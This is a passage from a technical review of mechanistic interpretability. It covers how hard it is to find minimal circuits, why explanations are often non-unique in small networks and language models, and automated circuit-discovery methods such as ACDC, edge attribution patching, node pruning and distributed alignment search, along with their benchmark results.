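The search becomes efficient if the researcher accepts a much weaker criterion. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one, the researcher can list the neurons in any order and consider removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so the behaviour must break somewhere along the list. Testing the network without the first half of the neurons narrows the search to one half of the list, and each further test halves the remaining range. For 1,000 neurons, about ten tests are enough. But the method guarantees only that one neuron in the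 resulting circuit is necessary, and all the others may be unnecessary.

Checking for backups also becomes manageable if the researcher suspects only a few neurons. A set of 20 neurons contains about a million possible groups, however large the rest of the network is, so the researcher can remove each group in turn and test whether the behaviour on a given input survives.

### What this means for trained networks

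These worst-case results imply that no method can be both fast and correct on every network, including networks built to be difficult, but a particular trained network may still be easy. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the local problem of finding a sufficient circuit into a type of NP-complete logic puzzle that existing solvers often handle well in practice. The results also concern circuits that reproduce the output exactly, whereas interpretability researchers usually accept a partial match. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting approximate outputs would make the search easier.

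Training might also produce networks with a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Existing methods often disagree with one another, include parts that aren't needed, or find circuits that fail on new inputs. They argue that a common automated method, which removes components one at a time if the behaviour changes little, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain both its successes and its failures. This is plausible, but poor results from current methods don't rule out a better method that exploits some structure nobody has noticed.

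Knowing a system's structure can make it much easier to check which inputs the system needs. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when a system can do without one of its inputs. Checking even a single deletion is coNP-complete in general, but Simas completed the check for a digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks with four possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations. The classifier is a decision tree, so it was enough to compare its leaves, which a transformer doesn't have. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen were needed to preserve every decision on all combinations.

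### An unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Swapping a variable requires a rule for reading its value from the activations and writing a new value back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes this rule as an invertible function φ for each layer that translates activations into new coordinates. The experimenter translates the activations from both runs, replaces one variable's coordinates in one run with those from the other, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. Each variable occupies its own neurons if φ leaves the activations unchanged, and a linear subspace if φ is a rotation.

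If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network perfectly under swaps between runs, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the network loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
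- The network solves the task.

The paper argues that these assumptions are reasonable. It shows, for instance, that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, ignoring rounding. The assumption that every output is reachable can fail in theory, but language models with large vocabularies seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The adding network from earlier shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the network adds A and B first, but a researcher claims that one layer carries B+C. The layer still contains enough information to recover all three inputs, so φ can compute B+C itself, put it in one coordinate and keep a full record of the input in the others. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the B+C coordinate with its value from (4, 5, 9). The new coordinates combine a B+C of 14 with a record of (1, 2, 3), which no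 ordinary input can produce. Whoever designs φ can therefore map this combination back to any activation, including one that makes the network output 15, as the false hypothesis predicts. Doing the same for every impossible combination gives an IIA of 100%, even though φ, rather than the network, computes B+C.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one from data. They trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer to take two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, IIA for the variables that record whether a pair matches fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally take this drop as a clue to where the network computes those variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

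The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeated the first or the second name. IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models also matched the algorithm after training, though less well, despite never learning the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

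Learned maps still failed in some cases. In the task with pairs, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of map, roughly the level of guessing. The researchers suspect that their non-linear maps were too small to learn this match. On the name task, the maps worked on held-out sentences but failed when the sentences used new names. Testing a map on inputs that differ in kind from its training data can therefore expose some false matches.

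Any restriction on the map is therefore part of the claim. "The third layer carries this variable" may be false if only linear maps count and true if non-linear maps also count. Two studies that report the same IIA with different kinds of map have not confirmed the same hypothesis. Choosing the restriction is difficult. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly from the start. The researchers find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

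### Learning the algorithm under a low-rank assumption

The method of Saulus and colleagues, which learns hidden factors instead of testing a proposed algorithm, depends on an assumption about the network's connections. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one neuron directly influences another. Their assumption is that A has low rank, which means that

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ,

where Q records which neurons feed each factor, R records which neurons each factor drives, and ⋄ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition. For 96 neurons, A has 9,216 yes-or-no entries. With five factors, Q and R have only 960 between them.

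In a system of this kind, the factors provably form a causal abstraction of the neurons. For any distribution of inputs, changing some neurons and then reading off the factors gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the factors directly. A neuron can belong to several factors, so the result doesn't need the common assumption that variables occupy separate neurons.

Low rank alone doesn't make the factors unique. Suppose neuron A influences C and D, while neuron B influences only C. Two factors can produce this pattern in three ways:

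| Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|
| A → C and D | B → C |
| A → C and D | A and B → C |
| A → D | A and B → C |

Saulus and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring each factor to have *anchors*, the input and output neurons that it shares with no other factor. None of the three arrangements has a full set of anchors. If the anchors exist, nobody needs to know in advance which neurons they are.

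The proofs show what follows if a network has this structure, but not whether trained networks have it. Most weights in a trained network aren't exactly zero, so nearly every neuron has some influence on the next layer. Low rank can therefore hold only approximately, and only if researchers treat weak influences as absent. Even when the factors are unique, someone has to work out what each one means.

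### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a different weakness. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a slight change to one of those inputs can make the circuit and the network disagree. They therefore use programs that verify neural networks to prove that the two agree throughout a region. For a circuit C in a network G, the condition is

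‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input,

where f_C and f_G are the outputs and δ is the allowed difference. To check it, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then ask the verifier for a bound on the difference between the outputs.

A second guarantee covers patching, in which the experimenter replaces activations outside the circuit. The verifier checks every value these activations could take over a region of inputs, rather than one average, so the result depends less on the experimenter's choice of replacement. But verifiers often use approximate bounds to save time, so a failure to certify a circuit may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

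Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ output x₁, v₄ and v₅ output x₁ ⊕ x₂ (which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, and 0 otherwise), and v₆ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs x₂.

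| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | Removing any group, and no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

Stronger guarantees take more checks. For a network of 144 components, the halving method finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about eight checks. Testing the components repeatedly until none can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take more than 10,000 checks. Each check may itself be a slow proof.

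The locally minimal circuit in the example still contains two useless components, v₂ and v₃. They cancel each other, so removing only one of them breaks the circuit. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, which Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Under monotonicity, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a circuit still worked after a whole group of components was removed, it would also work after all but one of them were put back. The one left out could then have been removed on its own, so the original circuit wasn't locally minimal.

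Monotonicity also helps researchers find the smallest circuit. If removing a few components breaks the network, every working circuit must contain at least one of them. A researcher can collect many such groups and look for the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each. Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on vision models that are standard in verification research, not on language models. Their circuits came with proofs of robustness, while tiny changes could break the circuits that sampling methods found.

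### Stating the assumptions

Linearity, low rank, anchors and monotonicity help narrow the search, but a high score doesn't show that any of them holds. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about a network's internals should disclose the assumptions those claims need. A score measures what happened when the researcher intervened, but whether that result singles out the proposed mechanism depends on the assumptions.

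Lin and Liu want researchers to state in a paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions in a separate section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the GPT-2 Small circuit of Wang and colleagues, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and the score captures the behaviour of interest.

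Lin and Liu examined ten papers, chosen from different parts of the field, to show that assumptions are rarely disclosed. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score as causal support without separating the two questions, and three did so in part. In a larger check of 30 papers, 19 or 26 did the same, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two coders.

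The larger check is weaker evidence than it appears because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have found a section on assumptions in the main text. They also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The results on alignment maps support disclosure even without these counts, because they show that an undisclosed restriction can decide the outcome. A more serious worry, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that researchers might paste in standard wording without testing anything.

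### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A critic could accept all this and still argue that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Adolfi and colleagues take this kind of pragmatic view, judging circuits by what they let people describe, predict or control. If two explanations make the same predictions wherever anyone will use them, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

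The toy network of Hadad and colleagues provides a test of this reply. The circuit {v₁} and the circuit {v₂, v₄} both reproduce the network's output on every input, so either is good enough for predicting the intact network. Now suppose that a component fails and always outputs 0:

| Failed component | Network's output | {v₁} predicts | {v₂, v₄} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | 0 | x₂ |
| v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |

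Each circuit correctly predicts one failure and misses the other. Anyone repairing or changing this network would need to know about both.

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small raise the same problem in a real network. A circuit that omits them would help explain how the model usually gets its answer, but would not be enough to stop it from doing so. To be sure of stopping a behaviour, a researcher needs a group of components that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. Finding a small group of this kind is one of the problems Adolfi and colleagues prove NP-hard.

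Testing more inputs removes some rival explanations. In Simas's example, a controller can rely on either of two hazard sensors if they always agree, but needs both if they can disagree. Simas proves that when every combination of inputs is possible, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that preserves all the decisions. There is no such guarantee for internal components. Even after testing all four possible inputs, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} remain rival explanations, and the only way to distinguish them is to change the components themselves.

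An explanation can therefore be useful for the inputs and interventions on which it has been tested, even if it isn't unique. To claim that the network has no other way to produce a behaviour, researchers would also have to show that the explanation is unique, because a single rival circuit would refute the claim.

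## Tiny networks in which every explanation can be counted

Hadad and colleagues built their toy network to have rival circuits, but a network that learned its task from data might have fewer. Nobody can tell how many explanations fit a large model, because a search that finds two may have missed thousands. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained multilayer perceptrons so small that they could list every candidate explanation of a given form and test each one. If several explanations pass the tests in a complete search, the criteria are not strict enough to single one out.

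Most of their networks learned logic gates. The main example is XOR, the operation written ⊕ in that toy network. A network needs only two inner neurons to compute it:

h₁ = A + B, h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This hand-written network isn't one of theirs, but it is convenient for following their four searches.

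### Four searches

The *circuit search* goes through the subsets of the network and keeps those that give the right answer on every input when run alone. Its only criterion is sufficiency. In the hand-written network, only the whole network passes, because removing any connection makes at least one answer wrong. Trained networks usually have more neurons than they need, so smaller subsets can also pass.

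The *interpretation search* looks for ways to read the neurons in each circuit that passed as logic gates. This requires choosing a threshold for each neuron that separates "false" from "true". The neuron h₁ stands for A OR B with a threshold of 0.5, but for A AND B with a threshold of 1.5. The neuron h₂ stands for A AND B at any threshold between 0 and 1.

Dependence rules out some of these readings, because each neuron's logical value must be determined by the values of the neurons that feed it. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both stand for A AND B. Both are false on the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the output is false on the first and true on the second, so this reading fails. Reading h₁ as A OR B and keeping h₂ as A AND B works, because the output is true exactly when h₁ is true and h₂ is false.

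The other two searches start from the algorithm. The *algorithm search* goes through formulas equivalent to XOR and checks, for each one, whether any set of activations in the network matches it perfectly under interchange interventions. The *mapping search* takes one formula and lists all the alignment maps that match perfectly. Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal maps, which leave out any activation the match doesn't need. Both searches therefore use an IIA of 100% as their criterion, and the mapping search adds a form of simplicity.

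### How many explanations passed

In one network trained on XOR, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

There are 56 XOR formulas at depth 3, where depth is the number of successive steps from the inputs to the output. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings. That number is a lower bound, because any of the other 54 formulas might also have matched. Most of them may not have, since only 4 of the 56 matched in a second XOR network.

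In the second network, interchange interventions eliminated 52 of 56 algorithms, even though all of them compute XOR correctly and would have passed any test of inputs and outputs. The circuit-first order left far more candidates in the same network, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One likely reason is that an interpretation only has to fit the states that the four inputs produce, whereas a swap can put the network into states that none of those inputs produces.

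The numbers grow quickly with the width of the network's layers:

| | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of explanations, algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

Complete enumeration quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of w neurons and one output has w² + 3w connections. Increasing w from 2 to 5 raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, and the number of possible subsets of connections from 1,024 to about a trillion. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, which leave out more than 30% of the network, so their circuit-first counts in these comparisons are also lower bounds.

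XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16. Such a weak test could explain the ties. Images of handwritten digits are far more varied, and the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in a small sub-network taken from a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of such images. However, this result covers only one small part of one network.

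Untrained networks also have many explanations. A later position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), lists this among several cases where standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If an explanation scores equally well on the copy, its score is not evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

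### What reduces the number

Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on more tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. Extra tasks may leave a network with less spare capacity, and so with fewer redundant ways to compute the same answer.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, varied the training of small perceptrons on Boolean tasks to find out when equivalent circuits arise. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more of them. Simpler tasks also produced more, which fits the idea that spare capacity leads to redundant circuits. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness, which gives little reason to expect that training sparser networks with these methods will yield a single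 explanation.

Simplicity is the obvious way to choose among explanations that pass every other test. It does remove some of them. A circuit with a useless connection loses to the same circuit without it, and a formula with a redundant gate loses to a shorter one. But it can't decide between explanations of equal size, and small networks have plenty of those. AND, OR and their negated variants each give one answer on a single pair of inputs and the opposite answer on the other three. Two gates of this kind feeding a third can compute XOR in eight ways, including these three:

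- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)
- (A OR B) AND (NOT A OR NOT B)

All eight use three gates. The first and third are arguably one algorithm, since NOT (A AND B) and (NOT A OR NOT B) are the same gate in different notation. The second differs because its inner variables record which input is the only true one. Counting gates gives no reason to prefer either algorithm.

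The alignment maps have the same problem. The 159 mappings had all already passed the minimality test, and more than 98% of the networks had no unique minimal mapping. A finer measure of simplicity could rule out more mappings, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three measures can disagree, so the explanation selected might then depend on which measure is used.

### Whether the survivors are really different

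The same mechanism can be counted many times, so a large count doesn't mean the network has that many mechanisms. Suppose a circuit works, and six other connections never affect its answers. Adding any combination of the six gives another working circuit, so one mechanism appears in the count 64 times. Interpretations can multiply in a similar way. If high activations may stand for "false" as well as "true", relabelling one neuron turns OR into NOR without changing the computation.

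The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sums up the objection, but the paper still lists non-uniqueness among the unsolved problems of circuit discovery. It also reports evidence that circuits reflect real structure in the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for the name task and the circuit for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their most important attention heads, although the two tasks have no wording in common. So much overlap would be surprising if circuits were arbitrary selections from a huge set of equally good ones.

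A better measure would record how much the surviving circuits differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which is about large language models, proposes one. Two circuits that both keep the model's performance within a small tolerance ε are enough for ordinary non-uniqueness, even if they differ in a single connection. *Strong* non-uniqueness requires two such circuits whose overlap is small, where overlap is

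|E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|,

the number of connections that the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The figure of 85 perfect circuits establishes only the ordinary kind.

Discounting duplicates wouldn't remove the problem entirely. The four formulas that matched the second XOR network are different algorithms, at least as written.

### Stricter tests

If several explanations meet the usual criteria equally well, researchers can add more criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of such ties. In *underspecification*, there are too few data to decide between explanations, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations count. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behavior, and the remedy is to test the network further with better-targeted interventions.

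*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", tried the second remedy on a tiny logic-gate network. The experimenters treated a whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. They then swapped activations between runs on the original input and an altered one. Several circuits scored perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity.

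One further score tested whether the environment could restore the original answer without the circuit, and another tested whether changing the environment destroyed the answer. With a good circuit, neither should happen. One set of neurons scored highest on both tests, which broke a tie left by sufficiency and necessity. But that set of neurons allows several circuits, each using a different subset of the connections, and the best of these circuits all had identical scores.

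This small demonstration, with four inputs and a handful of leading circuits, suggests that at least some of the ambiguity comes from testing only the circuit. It also suggests that experimenters should look for what the circuit leaves out, which is the purpose of Wang and colleagues' completeness condition.

### From tiny networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues proved by example that sufficiency, consistent interpretation, perfect IIA and minimality do not guarantee a unique explanation, even when the search is exhaustive and the task is trivial. If a researcher finds one explanation of a language model that passes these tests, they can't assume it is the only one.

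The counts don't carry over to large networks, and it isn't clear whether they would rise or fall. A language model has far more components, which should mean more candidate explanations. Researchers who study language models also usually accept approximate matches, which lets through more candidates than requiring zero error. But a language model does many more tasks, and in the small networks additional tasks reduced the number of explanations. Its behaviour can also be checked on millions of prompts instead of four inputs, which makes the test of each candidate stricter.

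Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, kept the enumeration complete in pretrained language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons, rather than subsets of the whole network. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with between one and two billion parameters.

Each question needed two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer in this example is France. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

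Very few of the 12 neurons were usually needed. The smallest subset that changed the preference ranged from one neuron to eight, depending on the question and the model. Often there was also more than one way to do it:

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the preference | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
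| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These subsets share no neuron, so they can't be the same circuit with idle parts added. They may still be parts of one mechanism that spreads the same information over many neurons. This fits the roughly additive effects of the 12 neurons. If each neuron has a small effect on the answer, any subset with a large enough combined effect will change it.

Yavuz's criterion is also weaker than the XOR study's, because it only requires a subset to be sufficient to change an answer, whereas a perfect circuit must be sufficient to produce it. He identified the non-overlapping subsets from the model's relative preference between two answers and didn't check what text the model then wrote.

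Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model had only a modest preference for the right answer (13 of 15 questions) than when its preference was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz treats this result as exploratory because he chose the dividing line between modest and strong after looking at some of the data. He also examined only 12 neurons per question, so groups elsewhere in the model might have worked just as well, even where he found no alternative.

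A separate experiment in the same paper exposes a weakness in the test for causal relevance. Yavuz gave a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so by the usual standard the 12 neurons matter to the task. But when he replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because these activations are nearly the same whatever the question. The neurons supply a roughly constant signal that the model depends on, and he found no evidence that they carry information about the particular city. A hypothesis that they store "Paris" would pass the zeroing test but fail if the experimenter swapped in activations from a question about Stockholm.

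## Searches in language models guided by causal criteria

Each extra neuron doubles the computation needed for a complete search like Yavuz's. LLaMA-13B has 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLP layers, and there are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to choose ten of these 1,640 components. Researchers therefore turn the criteria into a score and use an algorithm to look for components that score well.

### From written conditions to a mask

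Davies and colleagues did this in 2023 for the components that fetch the value of x, whose swap should change the answer if x differs (value dependence) but not if only the operation does (operation invariance). They gave every component a weight w between 0 and 1 and ran the model with

activation = w·v + (1 − w)·vₐ,

where v is the component's activation on the original input and vₐ its activation on the alternate. A component with w = 1 keeps its own activation, and one with w = 0 gets a complete swap. The blends in between matter only because they let gradient descent adjust all 1,640 weights at once. A penalty keeps the number of swapped components small, and after training the researchers rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

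With 90 training examples, the search selected nine attention heads and one MLP layer. The table shows the share of held-out cases in which the first digit of the model's answer was correct. The researchers did not check the other digits.

| Components swapped | Value dependence | Operation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% |
| Ten found using value dependence alone | 93% | 11% |
| Ten found using both conditions | 84% | 82% |

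The 82% is near the most one could expect, since the untouched model scores only 91% on operation invariance. The same ten components scored 84% and 91% on expressions with multiplication, which never appeared in the training examples. This is the best evidence that the components retrieve a value and take no part in the arithmetic.

These scores are for the ten components as a group, so they don't show that each one fetches x. The MLP layer is especially doubtful because it was also among the ten components found using value dependence alone, which probably carry the finished answer.

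### Testing one connection at a time

The method of Davies and colleagues works only if somebody can guess an inner step, such as fetching x. Researchers who want a circuit for a whole behaviour need less to begin with. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the kind of backwards search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs prompts that produce the behaviour, altered prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. It then works through the network's connections:

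1. Start at the output with every connection in place.
2. Choose a connection into the current component and replace the value it carries with the value from the altered prompt.
3. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model. If the gap has grown by less than τ, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing every connection into that component, move one component back towards the input and repeat.

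The gap is a *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and those connections covered all five types of component in the circuit they had identified.

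ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every connection, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, so this search takes about 32,000 passes. This is far fewer than the number of possible subsets, but only because ACDC never reconsiders a deletion. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, ACDC can delete the first one it reaches and must then keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found a case where the order of testing changed the result.

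The choice of replacement value mattered even more. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with values from altered prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. On the name task, values from altered prompts are usually safer, because zeros can put a trained model into states it doesn't normally enter. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit can't tell which replacement values will recover it correctly.

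### Estimating every effect at once

A gradient gives a much cheaper estimate of what each replacement would do. Suppose a connection carries the value e on the original prompt and e′ on the altered one, and L is a score such as the margin between the right and the wrong name. The estimated effect of the replacement is

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

which is the size of the change multiplied by how steeply the score responds to it. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every connection. *Edge attribution patching*, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The researcher keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

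On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. The gradient measures the slope at the starting point, while the true effect often levels off as the replacement proceeds. The method also fails if the score starts at its minimum, where the slope is zero, so it cannot use ACDC's usual measure, the KL divergence from the intact model.

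Even so, edge attribution patching matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues point out that these circuits are imperfect. They recommend running the fast method, edge attribution patching, first and then ACDC on what remains. This combination worked better than edge attribution patching alone on the documentation task.

A later refinement averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the original prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared it with other methods on the same models and tasks. They defined faithfulness as

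f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the margin between two answers, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component replaced. A circuit with f = 1 has the same margin as the network. They measured f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and scored each method by the average distance from 1, so that lower scores are better. These are the results on the name task:

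| Method | Forward passes | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | One per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | Two | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Same, with averaged gradients | A fixed number for each of five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | A training run | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |
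| Gradient scores for whole components | A fixed number | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Exact patching did badly on Qwen, even though the faster methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this was because it runs so slowly that they used fewer examples, and because it measures each connection alone. Measuring each effect more precisely doesn't help much if the effects depend on one another. On a network that the team had trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections below the false ones more often than not. It scored 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best gradient method scored 0.81.

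### Pruning whole components

Whole components score badly in that comparison because keeping one attention head means keeping all its connections. Researchers more interested in which heads and neurons take part can search for those directly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, simultaneously trained masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons, for a total of 55,465 masks in GPT-2 Small. Each mask blends an original and an altered activation, much as in the LLaMA-13B search.

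Training rewards a circuit for matching the full model's predictions and ranking the right answer above a wrong one, and penalises it for every part it keeps. If a block's mask ends at zero, everything inside the block is removed too. On sentences about the dates of wars, the search kept 9 of the 144 heads, half the MLP layers and under a fifth of the MLP neurons. The remaining circuit ranked a valid year above an invalid one 99.2% of the time.

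The smaller circuits weren't always more faithful. On the name task, the search removed 76% of the heads, compared with 43% for Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns a mask over connections. But the search's circuit diverged more from the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Haider and colleagues counted a head as removed by Edge Pruning only if it had effectively lost all its connections, which makes methods that remove connections look less thorough.

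| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Node pruning at several levels | 350 seconds | 6 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33 GB |
| DiscoGP (masks over connections and weights) | 2,926 seconds | 18 GB |

The memory figure for edge attribution patching is high because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset at once, so smaller batches would presumably reduce it. They also report that the circuit this method found for the name task got no answers right, which is hard to reconcile with the method's near-perfect score on the same model and task in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. The two studies chose circuit sizes differently, and such choices can evidently change how methods rank.

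Node pruning needed only a single 40 GB graphics processor to run on Llama-3.1-8B, and it removed 91% of that model's heads on the name task. However, it outputs a list of parts without showing which ones exchange information or what each one computes.

### Searching for a proposed variable

In the algorithm-first order, the search starts from a proposed variable instead. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for that variable by training the directions in the linear swap that Feucht and colleagues used.

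Take the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers with a "carry the one" step. The researcher chooses a layer, a word position and a number of directions k, and starts with k random perpendicular directions. The model then runs on "17 + 25" with its activation along those directions replaced by the one from "30 + 47". The second sum has no carry. If the directions hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. Initially it almost certainly won't, so the search adjusts the directions to make 32 more probable and repeats this with many other pairs of sums. The training loss is

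L = Σ CE(N(b, s), H(b, s)),

where N and H are the outputs of the network and the high-level causal model after the swap, as in the formula for IIA, and CE (cross-entropy) is large when the network gives the causal model's answer a low probability. Afterwards the researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

DAS avoids enumerating directions, but someone still has to choose the layer and position. Mueller and colleagues ran it at every layer and at a few hand-picked positions. They compared it with *desiderata-based masking*, which learns a mask as Davies and colleagues did, but over the individual numbers in one activation. They also applied masking to features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features. The simplest method they tested was swapping the whole activation.

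The table shows IIA on Llama-3.1 8B averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two variables come from multiple-choice science questions, where the hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter.

| Variable | DAS | Mask over neurons | Mask over autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
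| Letter of the right choice | 88% (99%) | 85% (100%) | 74% (94%) | 68% (100%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |
| Carry in addition | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |

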